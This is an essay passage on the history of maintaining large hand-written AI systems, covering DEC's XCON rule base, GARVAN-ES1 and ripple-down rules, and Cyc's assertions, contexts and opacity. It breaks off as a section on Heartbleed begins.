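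## What maintaining large expert systems required

Digital Equipment Corporation had to keep changing its expert system R1, which its engineers called XCON, for as long as the company used it. Most of the computers Digital sold had a unique configuration, and the company regularly introduced new parts for them. The engineers therefore spent years finding out whether people can change one part of a large rule-based system and predict what else will change.

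### How R1 grew

R1's first version, from April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott recalls guessing from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, and he was surprised that the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Experts tended to remember an exception only when they saw the program get it wrong. For two subtasks they swore they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as ordinary Lisp procedures. The experts had left things out, and he later replaced the procedures with rules.

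Late in 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital began using it regularly in January 1980 and hoped it would soon get at least 90 per cent of orders right. But from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of parts, mistakes in the order as entered, and confusion by the person reporting. That suggests wrong or missing rules were at fault in roughly 16 per cent of orders.

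McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University rewrote R1 in a newer rule language, OPS5. This took about four person-months, longer than he had expected. The new version had only about 500 rules but could do slightly more than the old one. The team dropped about 100 rules that checked whether a subtask was finished, and the new language made another 50 unnecessary. The team eliminated a further 150 by removing duplication, replacing groups of special rules with general ones, and simplifying the program's strategies. McDermott concluded that people probably have to build such programs piece by piece, but that this tends to leave the knowledge "convoluted" and harder for a maintainer to understand. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

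The program was soon larger than before:

| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1982 | 2,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The figures for 1982 and 1983 come from a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant of Digital and McDermott, as reported in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*. The last figure comes from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), which also reports that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, and that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

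### Taking over someone else's rules

Digital had planned to maintain the program itself, but most of the engineers it chose had no experience of AI, and none knew the language McDermott had written the rules in. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), reports that they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. By then the program had about 1,000 rules.

The new maintainers spent some of that year learning an unfamiliar kind of programming. McDermott found that they took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, and could then make suitable changes when someone reported a fault. In October 1980, two members of the group extended R1 to a second computer model, the VAX-11/750. People who had not written R1 could evidently learn to change it, at least while it had fewer than a thousand rules and its author visited monthly.

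Digital set up a fourteen-week course in AI for its next maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship at a university or with one of its own AI groups. It did not expect them to learn from the rules alone, and Naur would have advised much the same approach. When Digital took on XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff choose parts, it had to train another team because XCON's maintainers had no time to spare. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

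### Conditions that kept the work in order

One reason the rules were hard to edit is that many of their conditions had little to do with computer hardware. McDermott printed an English version of a rule about multiplexer interfaces, which are circuit boards that connect a computer to many terminals. Such a board plugs into slots on a backplane, and its cables need room on a panel. In simplified form, the rule's conditions are:

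1. The current subtask is to put boards into the backplanes in a box.
2. The program has chosen a board to place.
3. That board is a multiplexer interface.
4. The board has no panel space yet.
5. Working memory lists the type and number of slots the board needs.
6. A suitable backplane has that many free slots.
7. Working memory lists the current load on that backplane.
8. Working memory lists the backplane's position in the box.

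If all eight conditions hold, the rule starts a subtask to check that there is enough panel space for a multiplexer, but it does not place the board.

A hardware engineer would recognise the conditions about the type of board and the free slots as facts about computers. The other six mostly record how far the program has got, so the rule depends on other rules having already fired. Suppose an engineer reorganises the program so that it calculates the load on a backplane only after placing a board. The multiplexer rule will then never match, even though its text is unchanged and still makes sense. A more general rule for placing boards may fire instead, and the program will then install multiplexers without checking that there is room for their cables.

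A condition that looks useless can still matter because of conflict resolution. Suppose the engineer sees that the multiplexer rule makes no use of the backplane's position and deletes the condition that mentions it. If the general rule also mentions the backplane's position, the shortened rule no longer uses all of the general rule's facts, so it loses the priority that R1 gave to more specific rules. The deleted condition may have been there only to give the rule that priority, but the engineer could not have learned this from the rule itself.

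Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare". None of them worked at Digital, so this is not a maintainer's description. They write that large rule-based systems are hard to maintain because nobody usually states what each rule is for.

### How many pairs of rules could interact

An engineer who adds a rule may have to consider how it interacts with any of the others. Among n rules, the number of possible pairs is

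n(n − 1)/2

XCON grew from 750 rules in 1980 to 6,200 in 1987, about an eightfold increase. The number of possible pairs of rules grew about 68-fold, from about 281,000 to about 19.2 million.

Most of these pairs never competed, because McDermott had divided the rules by subtask and a rule generally fired only during its own subtask. If, for example, the 750 rules fell into 30 subtasks of 25 rules each, each subtask would have 300 pairs. Only 9,000 pairs could then compete, about 3 per cent of the total.

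After that, the number of competing pairs depends on where people put the new rules. If Digital had reached 6,200 rules by adding more subtasks of 25 rules each, there would have been about 74,000 competing pairs, and each new rule would still have competed with only about 24 others. If it had put all the new rules into the original 30 subtasks, each subtask would have had about 207 rules, and there would have been nearly 640,000 competing pairs. Supporting a new disk drive would probably have meant adding rules to existing subtasks, because the program already had to place drives.

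Rules in different subtasks could still affect each other through the facts they left behind. If a rule puts a disk drive in a second cabinet, a later subtask may have to choose a longer cable. McDermott had designed the subtasks to run in order and depend only loosely on each other, so an engineer could usually ignore the earlier ones. Counting pairs also leaves out faults that involve more than two rules, as in the cabinet example.

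There is good evidence that McDermott's divisions worked, at least at first. In 1980, a factory manager complained that R1 was less useful than it should be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. The complaint shocked McDermott, because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. But about a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the factory usually assembled what it could from them and asked the customer about the rest, so it needed a plan for the parts it had. McDermott and two of Digital's engineers made R1 configure these orders a second time, leaving out any part that needed something the customer had not ordered. The change took about 50 new rules and less than a month of one person's work.

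The factory then asked for a way to follow special instructions from customers who were buying many similar computers. McDermott's team wrote about 100 rules that were triggered when such an instruction applied. These rules changed the working memory to suit the instruction, and the ordinary rules then ran as usual. Neither addition required much change to the existing rules.

Davis and King had seen this advantage in rules that never call each other. But the second-disk rule showed that an easy addition is not always safe, and McDermott had just spent four person-months cleaning up after an earlier period of easy additions.

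### The rewrite in RIME

By 1987, Digital was writing a successor to XCON in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". Broadly, the developers had to state each rule's role in a decision, such as proposing a step or choosing between proposals. In R1, that role was often implicit in the rule's conditions and in conflict resolution.

In the cabinet example, one rule could propose the middle slot for a disk drive and another could propose the top slot. A separate rule could make the program prefer the middle slot when both are free. An order with one drive and a fan would then fit into one cabinet. In the original version, an engineer had to count the rules' conditions to find out which slot the program preferred.

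Digital was still rewriting XCON in RIME when Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version would be to maintain. They could evaluate its potential but couldn't yet tell whether its rules would stay clear after several years of the product changes that had complicated the old ones. Bachant's involvement makes their account of the old XCON more credible, though, because she had worked on it at Digital and had little reason to exaggerate its faults, except perhaps to justify the rewrite.

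Yen and colleagues proposed a similar remedy in their language CLASP, in which each operation has a stated procedure for choosing among the methods that apply. An operation that displays a car's status, for example, could run every applicable method, so that a warning about low brake fluid would not displace one about tyre pressure. They thought this would make rules more predictable, but they illustrated it only with simple examples.

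### A profitable program that was hard to change

Much of the work on XCON extended what the program could do and had nothing to do with confusion. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, break down some 2,500 rules that people added to the original program. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and another 15 per cent widened the task to include such things as the layout of cables and cabinets, so about half of the new rules were there because Digital wanted the program to do more. Slightly less than 40 per cent made major refinements to the program's existing knowledge, and the remaining 10 per cent made minor improvements to its output.

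Existing rules also had to change with the products. According to Wright (1993), Digital estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed each year. Wright considered the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid their most serious drawback. When Digital replaced one disk drive with another, somebody had to revise the rules about drives, and even a perfectly clear program would have needed many of the same edits.

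The number of edits alone could still make the program harder to understand. Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. If the changes fell on rules at random, only about a quarter of the rules would be the same after two years, and an engineer's knowledge of the program would go out of date almost as fast. New products account for the large number of changes, but not for Soloway and colleagues' finding that each change was becoming harder to make.

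Still, XCON was a clear commercial success. Bobrow and colleagues report that it could configure more than 97 per cent of orders for VAX-11 computers and had taken over 50 person-years to develop. The lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, from Middlesex University, put its savings at about $25 million a year. Even at $100,000 per person-year, development would have cost about $5 million, a fifth of one year's savings. Digital also kept using the approach. In 1989, Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* reviewed a decade of lessons from building what had become a group of configuration programs.

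Conventional programs might have been worse. Digital had tried and failed three times to automate the task with them before McDermott began. Bobrow and colleagues attributed these failures partly to the difficulty of seeing how the parts of a conventional program interacted, and thought that explicit rules had made XCON easier to change. That is plausible, but the earlier projects were also written by different people who started with less knowledge of the problem, so their failure is weak evidence for the advantage of rules.

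Digital could also tolerate mistakes and learn from them. If XCON left out a cable, the customer's computer might be delayed, but a technician would usually notice and could report the error, and an engineer could then correct the rule. XCON's success therefore shows that people can keep a large rule-based system useful for years without being able to foresee all the effects of their changes. It gives much less reassurance about systems whose first serious mistake would be hard to undo.

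### GARVAN-ES1 and corrections that stay local

GARVAN-ES1, a medical program in Sydney, became difficult to maintain with only about a tenth as many rules as XCON. It interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research, adding comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners. It went into routine use in 1984, produced about 6,000 interpretations a year, and eventually had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

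Paul Compton, who had helped to build it, came to think that the trouble began with how people had obtained the rules. Compton and Jansen argued that experts justify their decisions rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the situation. A pathologist might say that a patient has an underactive thyroid because TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. This is a good reason to think the patient's thyroid is unhealthy, but TSH can also rise temporarily as someone recovers from another serious illness, and the pathologist may not think to mention this until such a patient turns up. The reason was adequate for the first patient but became misleading when an engineer turned it into a rule for every patient.

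Compton and Jansen's solution, ripple-down rules, stored each correction with the case that prompted it. Gaines and Compton explain the method in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (1995), using rules from a rebuilt version of GARVAN-ES1. The program's default conclusion is that the patient has no thyroid disorder. One rule changes this to diagnosis 32 if two measures of thyroid hormone are low. An exception to that rule changes the diagnosis to 11 if TSH is also high.

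Suppose a new patient meets all these conditions but should have diagnosis 15. The program shows the expert the earlier patient whose case led to the exception and lists how the two differ. Only the new patient's record lists her as sick. The expert uses this difference to add an exception to the exception: if the patient is sick, the diagnosis is 15. The program tests this new rule only on patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11 from the rule above it, so it cannot change the result for anyone else. The expert has to compare the new patient only with earlier patients who came under that one rule.

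The same method would have prevented the trouble with the cabinet. The engineer could have attached the second-disk rule to the extra-cabinet rule as an exception, so that the program would use the top slot, if it was still free, instead of adding a cabinet for a disk drive. An order with one drive and a fan never reaches the extra-cabinet rule, so the exception could not have affected it. In an order with two drives and a fan, the fan would have taken the top slot of the first cabinet before the program considered the exception, and the second drive would correctly have gone into the next cabinet.

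When Compton and Jansen rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 this way, it needed about 550 rules, each simpler than before. People could add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. The smaller number of rules is weak evidence for the method, since McDermott's team had made R1 a third smaller just by rewriting it. Rebuilding may also explain part of the increase in speed, because people rebuilding a program already know much of what it should do. But the increase was fortyfold, assuming an eight-hour day, which is more than one would expect from practice alone.

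Later systems are better evidence because people built them with ripple-down rules from the start. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a survey of programs in regular use, describes PEIRS, which commented on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A doctor training in chemical pathology wrote its roughly 2,000 rules, most of them while the program was in use. According to the survey, customers of Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that grew out of this work, have built more than 800 knowledge bases, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Pathologists typically add a rule in a minute or two. For one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, they spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year.

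Compton has a small shareholding in the company, and some of these figures come from its website. Even so, they are strong evidence that a rule-based system can stay manageable with thousands of rules. The largest of these knowledge bases has more than twice as many rules as XCON had in 1987, and its users maintain it themselves after a few days' training. But interpreting a laboratory report is easier to divide up than XCON's task was. The program chooses comments for a finished set of results, whereas each of XCON's decisions changed the situation for the next one.

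Ripple-down rules also make it harder to understand a rule on its own. The new rule in the thyroid program, read by itself, gives diagnosis 15 to anyone who is sick. To know what it means, a reader has to follow the path to it and collect the conditions of the rules above. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) gives an example from a program that identifies animals. Its rule for a panther mentions only the colour black, but the full rule is that the animal does not croak, has black spots and is black. This dependence on the rules above is part of the reason people can change ripple-down rules safely.

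The expert may also have to enter the same knowledge in several branches if the program can give only one conclusion per case. Richards's animal program has five rules that name animals, and making it also classify each one as a mammal or an amphibian would require five more. Later versions of the method reduce this repetition by allowing several conclusions per case. But a discovery that affected many diagnoses could still require a correction in every branch where the old belief appeared, and the method gives less help with finding all of those branches.

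A local correction can still be wrong. The program can check the expert's decision to give sick patients diagnosis 15 against the cases it has stored, but a future patient may be sick and still need diagnosis 11. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to deal with this by having a program warn its users when a case seemed to be beyond its competence. Without such a warning, somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it. At St Vincent's, a pathologist checked the comments that PEIRS produced. Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers now issue more than 80 per cent of their patient-specific reports without a person checking them first.

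## Cyc and its thirty million assertions

XCON and the pathology programs each did one narrow job. Cyc is the closest anyone has come to building a general AI by hand, and people have worked on it for about four decades. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and moved it to its own company, Cycorp, in 1995. His work on AM and its successor had convinced him that a program soon runs out of things to discover unless it has broad common-sense knowledge. He planned to have people enter that knowledge by hand until Cyc could learn the rest by reading.

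In *Cyc*, a 2025 history of the project, Liu estimates that the system contained about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. An assertion is one fact or rule stored as a logical sentence. Liu concludes that Cyc failed, because it never began to learn on its own and there is no evidence that it is generally intelligent. This does not settle whether Cyc was transparent, since a program can fail at its task and still be easy to understand.

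### One assertion and one argument

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the rule that people love their children as an example of common sense. In CycL, the logical language that Cyc's staff write in, it would look roughly like this:

(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y)) (loves ?X ?Y))

The terms with question marks are variables. The line means that if X is a person and X is a parent of Y, then X loves Y. Someone who has learned the notation can read the rule in a few seconds. Like nearly everything in Cyc, it is true only by default, so people can add exceptions for one parent or for a whole class of parents.

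Many everyday facts need several assertions. A single assertion linking John, Mary and a book could record that he gave it to her, but it would have no place for the date or the library where it happened. Cyc's staff therefore create an object that stands for the event. Separate assertions then identify John as the giver, Mary as the receiver and the book as the thing given. Someone can add the date later without editing the other assertions, but a reader who sees only one of them learns very little.

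Even specialists can misread CycL at first. Lenat and Marcus print an attempt by the language model GPT-3 to translate into CycL an English question about whether the person addressed had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day in 2022. The result briefly amazed the Cyc team because it looked close to correct. But it had a calendar date touching the blue object, and nothing in it stood for the person addressed. Although the formula was only eleven lines long, it was full of sensible words like "located" and "touched".

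To show how Cyc reasons, Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. In English, the argument goes like this:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves their daughter.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so this person knows that their daughter walked.
3. The daughter had never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
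4. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

The program works in a less natural order. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. But it uses the same steps, and a reader can challenge any of them. For example, someone watching on a blurry video call might not know who had walked.

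Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments with about a hundred steps, and they warn that a very long chain of usually true steps can lead to an error. If each of 100 steps independently held 99 per cent of the time, all of them would hold only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). MYCIN's certainty factors would have shown this doubt building up. A former Cycorp employee, posting on the forum Hacker News in 2019 as catpolice, recalled that the company had tried something like probabilities, but nobody felt confident about choosing the numbers, and long chains left conclusions with very low confidence. Cyc instead uses coarse labels for high and low likelihood, so a person reading a hundred-step argument has to judge much of the accumulated doubt without help.

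Cyc also gathers arguments on both sides of a question. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc uses the more specific argument and answers "Basque". A reader who found only the rule about Spaniards would have predicted the wrong answer, because that rule doesn't mention the one about Vitoria.

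### What an assertion takes from its context

An assertion holds only within a context, which Cyc's staff call a microtheory. Cyc can therefore name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and also answer that there are none in the real world. Contexts save a lot of writing, because an assertion in the context for 2023 doesn't need to begin with "In the year 2023". They can also inherit assertions from each other. For example, the context for Canadian professional hockey includes the assertions from the contexts for hockey, professional sports and Canadian sports, among others.

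The assumptions behind an assertion in Cyc belong to a named context that a reader can look up, so Cyc makes explicit some of what R1's rules left implicit. Lenat and Marcus count about 10,000 of these contexts.

Looking up Cyc's contexts can take a while. Liu reports that some contexts in ResearchCyc, a version for academics, were 50 levels down the hierarchy. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied that version in 2010, found that every context also had a direct link to the top, which made the real hierarchy hard to reconstruct. They wrote that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right context for an assertion. Choosing the wrong one can matter as much as getting the assertion wrong. If a rule's context is too broad, Cyc may apply the rule where it is false, and if the context is too narrow, Cyc may fail to find the rule where it applies.

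### From records and slots to a thousand reasoners

In its first years, Cyc stored knowledge in records with named slots and ran if-then rules like those of an expert system. According to Lenat and Marcus, it became clear over those years that Cyc needed a language that could express almost anything people say to each other, such as what one government wants another to worry about. By the late 1980s, the staff were writing its assertions in CycL.

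In CycL, logic determines what an assertion means, regardless of which program reasons with it. Without a meaning fixed by logic, an entry's meaning depends partly on how the inference engine uses it. A programmer who improves the engine may then change the meaning of thousands of entries, and somebody has to check them. According to Liu, the staff had re-entered about a million assertions by hand by 1995 because of the change of language, which took 100 person-years.

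People write each of Cyc's assertions in CycL, a clean language that did not make reasoning fast. The system therefore also stores copies in other forms that suit particular reasoning programs. Cyc had 20 of these special-purpose programs by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One recognises quadratic equations and applies the usual formula, and another balances chemical equations.

A more general reasoner handles relations like location, which carry over from one link to the next. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a slow program would follow the links from Austin to Texas, the United States, North America, Earth, the Solar System and finally the Milky Way. This reasoner works out beforehand every pair in which one place contains the other, then looks up the answer in one step. The seven places have six links but 7 × 6/2 = 21 pairs. If an engineer deleted the link between North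 America and Earth, 12 of the 21 stored pairs would lose their support. The engineer can read the one assertion that changed, but its effects are in a separate store that people do not normally read.

When someone asks Cyc a question, the fastest reasoner that can make progress does so, and all the reasoners then work on the simpler problem that remains. This continues until they solve it or time runs out. Cyc also interrupts reasoners that take longer than they estimated. Cyc may therefore miss an answer that follows from its assertions, or find it in 30 seconds but not in three. Someone who had read every assertion could not tell which answers Cyc would find in a given time. Liu reports that by 2007 a user could adjust more than 150 settings for each query, though Cycorp found that six combinations were enough for almost all of its test questions.

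Cyc also had a general theorem prover, meant as a last resort after its special reasoners. Lenat admits in a footnote to the 2023 paper that more than a million queries in a row had reached the theorem prover and timed out, and that older records showed the same pattern going back decades. About ten years before the paper, Cycorp quietly turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. The theorem prover was probably the easiest part of Cyc's reasoning for a logician to describe, but it had contributed almost nothing for decades before the people who maintained it noticed.

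### What Lenat and Marcus claim for it

The main argument for Cyc's transparency is that its reasoning can be traced. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc records every step behind each argument for or against an answer, along with the source of each fact and rule. Templates turn the steps into stilted but readable English. A user can keep asking why until the answers reach basic statements that somebody entered. Lenat and Marcus point out that language models could not give a sound account of this kind in 2023.

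In the 2019 Hacker News discussion, a Cycorp employee described one of the company's couple of thousand common-sense tests, which asked whether a person would dislike touching an incandescent bulb while the lamp was on. Cyc answered yes and gave more than twenty lines of reasons. Some were useful, such as the fact that a lit bulb is too hot to touch. Others were steps that no person would bother to state, including that the bulb is a physical part of itself.

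Another participant quickly noticed that the argument depended on the lamp being on, even though a bulb stays hot for a while after someone turns it off. Cyc may have had other assertions about cooling, but a stranger with no access to the system had found a plausible weakness just by reading its reasons, which is strong evidence that Cyc's traces are useful. The employee agreed that such reasoning was very complicated and said that the staff chose how much physical detail to include, since they would otherwise end up reasoning about atoms.

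Traces can also give people something to test. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them probably meaningless. Cyc looked for chains of causes that could explain them. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to a disturbance in how the body breaks down bone, and so to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check in the patient's records without trusting Cyc or understanding how it found the chain.

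The clinic also wanted help finding patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that was supposed to take queries in ordinary English and give its reasons for choosing each patient. A doctor could use those reasons to spot a patient chosen because of an outdated diagnosis. They would be less helpful for finding patients the system had wrongly left out, because nobody would think to ask about them.

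### Adding facts and foreseeing their effects

Adding to Cyc is fairly easy. For example, someone can keep the default that teachers spend most of their working day sitting down and add an exception for gym teachers, then another for one gym teacher who is recovering from an injury. A tool warns the writer when a new assertion seems to contradict an old one, so the writer can work out which context each belongs in. Outside researchers have also added to it. In 2009, Sarjant and colleagues expanded the common-sense knowledge in ResearchCyc by about 30 per cent, using simple text matching to propose additions and Cyc to check them.

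The tool can find contradictions, but it can't list everything a new assertion will lead Cyc to conclude. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc would yield tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps would yield trillions of trillions. This is a strength, as they say, but it also means nobody can read through all the effects of a change.

Cyc's staff wanted it to know that nothing is both a moose and a mouse. Stating this separately for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would have taken on the order of a hundred million assertions. Instead, they entered the standard biological classification and added one rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. This rule is easy to understand. But if somebody forgot to enter that moose are a kind of deer, the rule would make Cyc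 conclude that no moose is a deer, and a reader looking for the cause would have to notice that an assertion was missing.

Assertions that look fine separately can also combine badly. Liu retells an early case in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after being melted. People had entered the true assertion that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. The mistake was easy to understand and repair once someone had seen it, but the writer of the rule about bronze had no particular reason to think about statues.

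According to Lenat and Marcus, people check every assertion by hand for accuracy, generality and context before it goes into Cyc. They can't have spent long on most of them. At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours, or about eight minutes for each of 30 million assertions, including all the programming. Around 1990, the staff estimated that a single rule took 80 minutes. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about 70 cents after 2015, which at Cycorp's labour costs would pay for less than a minute's work. Later assertions may have been simpler, and better tools surely helped. Even so, a minute is not much time to choose the right context, let alone consider how an assertion might combine with millions of others.

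### What employees saw

The two authors describe how Cyc was supposed to work, but catpolice, a former employee, described working on it. catpolice praised Cycorp, saying that its staff were very smart and had made real technical advances in the inference engine, but called the code "the biggest mess I have ever seen". catpolice had spent whole days scrolling through versions of entire systems that did much the same things but were written 20 years apart, with no sign of which ones still worked or which one people should use.

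Colleagues disagreed about what Cyc was for, what it was good at and even how it worked. Lenat would be confused about why some task was hard because he misunderstood how Cyc worked. Programmers with a deadline often wrote an algorithm by hand to produce an answer that Lenat thought Cyc should derive from general principles. They didn't tell him, because they had to get another demonstration working by the next day. In catpolice's judgment, a great deal of what Cyc produced for customers came from such algorithms.

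Lenat's own account is closer to catpolice's than it first appears. He and Marcus write that when Cyc was too slow at a task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided all those steps. This often led to a new special-purpose reasoner. Lenat saw these reasoners as shortcuts to answers that Cyc could in principle reach from its general knowledge, while catpolice thought they did much of Cyc's reasoning.

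The difference matters a lot to someone reading a trace. Suppose a programmer writes a procedure to find which employees of two companies have probably met, and it works for the one database in tomorrow's demonstration. The trace may correctly show that the procedure concluded Alice and Bob have met. But a reader who takes this for common-sense reasoning about meetings will expect Cyc to do equally well with two families or two schools. Lenat evidently made this kind of mistake about his own system, much as readers of his thesis had overestimated AM's CANONIZE.

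Another employee, brundolf, who was then still at Cycorp, said in the same discussion that the company made its money from one-off contracts, some with continuing licences, and that it still installed the system for customers in a fairly ad hoc way. The programmers wrote in their own dialect of Lisp, which another program translated into Java. catpolice called the translation "madness" but had heard that it made sense at the time. Someone else with knowledge of the system pointed out that it gave programmers meaningful error reports.

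catpolice was one anonymous person who had left partly out of doubt that Cyc would lead to AGI, and nobody outside Cycorp can check the claims about the code. Another former employee remembered Lenat quite differently. This person had worked there as a teenage intern, and recalled after Lenat's death that he obviously understood every detail of how the technology worked. A summer intern may not have been in a good position to judge this, but the two accounts may also describe different periods. According to one of the first people hired on the project, a single person could write the whole code base in the 1980s. By 2019, catpolice thought it was so big that replacing just the inference engine would be a herculean task. All the programmers dreamed of doing it, but their plans did not agree in the details.

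That history fits Naur's view that a program depends on people who have a theory of it. According to one account of Cyc's early work on botany, professional botanists would puzzle over how to express a fact in CycL. If they could not agree, they asked Lenat, who would draw some diagrams and come up with the right representation. If that was typical, much of the reasoning behind the knowledge base was in one person's head. Lenat died on 31 August 2023, as Erdem announced in *Douglas B. Lenat* (2023).

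### What outsiders could find out

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a list of questions he expected Cyc to be able to answer. *CYC: Building HAL*, an account from the University of New Mexico, says that he found Cyc impressive as an experiment but rather unstable, and hardly able to perform outside a narrow range. He never got to ask most of his questions. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a later mailing-list message about his report, estimates that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic descriptions had led Pratt to expect. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, an expert who had studied the published descriptions still could not predict what the system would do.

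According to the same message, shortly before Pratt's visit the staff had cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundant assertions. The number of assertions is therefore a poor guide to how much Cyc contains or how hard it is to understand, and Cyc may well have been easier to understand after the cut.

Outsiders could examine a small part of Cyc from 2001, when Cycorp released OpenCyc, which consisted mainly of the upper levels of Cyc's classification of things. Cycorp later offered ResearchCyc to academics. A person who had looked through OpenCyc said in the 2019 discussion that it was full of strangely specific material, such as fine distinctions between species of tapeworm, and had very little about daily life. An employee replied that Cyc had plenty of common sense but even more of everything else. Customers paid for specialised knowledge, and facts that somebody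 had already classified were quicker to enter. Both accounts could easily be right, since OpenCyc was only a fragment and the outsider could not search the rest.

The most telling complaint came from an ally of Lenat's, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI that relies only on neural networks. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that it was very difficult for an outsider to determine what Cyc had achieved. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents, abilities and limits. Several organisations had evaluated it privately, but the results were never published. Eight years later Marcus and Lenat wrote a paper presenting Cyc as a model of trustworthy AI, which also lacks such an evaluation.

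### Size, age and secrecy

These complaints have at least three different causes, and only one of them would necessarily apply to another large hand-written AI.

The rule about parents and children is as readable among 30 million assertions as it was among a thousand, and a five-step argument still has five steps. But in a larger knowledge base, the writer of a new assertion has more contexts to choose from, and the assertion might combine with more existing ones. Dividing the work among more people did not solve this. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work lacked coherence. Size therefore mainly makes Cyc harder to predict and change, and it would do so even if all of its code were new and public.

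Age accounts for most of the mess that catpolice described, such as two systems written 20 years apart for the same job. Cycorp had also designed its way of sharing the knowledge base before modern tools for tracking changes existed. Each specialist worked on a separate running copy and sent the changes to a central one, which could cause problems if the copies differed too much. The company had mostly finished a better tool, but few people used it. catpolice thought that a few years of concentrated work on a new inference engine, together with the most useful part of the old knowledge base, would produce something much easier to use. McDermott's rewrite of R1 suggests that this was realistic, though he had only 750 rules to deal with. People put off rewriting larger systems for longer, so size makes the effects of age worse.

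Secrecy explains why so few people outside Cycorp know how Cyc worked, but not why its own staff disagreed about it, since they could read the code. Goetz and Sandvik (1994) discussed in an online newsgroup how to get hold of Cyc. It was free, but users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Phil Goetz had asked for the forms about seven months earlier, and they had never come. Customers later gave Cycorp further reasons for secrecy. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs among them, and such clients do not want others to learn about their methods. catpolice added that many staff would have liked the project to be more open, but that the company put no resources into making it so.

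According to Liu, Cycorp took down most of its public documentation between 2014 and 2016. It stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017, explaining that people had been confusing the fragment with Cyc itself, and ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Conesa and colleagues could read ResearchCyc's assertions and still had trouble with how it arranged its contexts, so openness alone would not have made Cyc clear. But access let them identify the problem and publish it, and Cycorp could have benefited from more such criticism.

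Cycorp still had customers when Lenat died. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) argues, as Lenat did, that AI needs explicit common sense, but it describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and suggests that other researchers may not have taken up its approach partly because it was closed. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a systematic outside evaluation of Cyc. Its traces may be as complete as Lenat and Marcus say, but few people outside Cycorp and its customers can request one.

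## How long faults survive in code that anyone can read

Few people outside Cycorp could read Cyc's code, but anyone can read the code of OpenSSL, Bash or the Linux kernel. These programs are not AI systems, but people wrote them by hand, a great many computers depend on them, and their public records often show when a fault was introduced and when it was fixed. If people understood whatever code they could read, they should have found the serious faults in these programs fairly quickly.

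### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2012 it gained a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that the computer at the other end of a quiet connection is still there:

1. The first computer sends a short message and a number giving the message's length.
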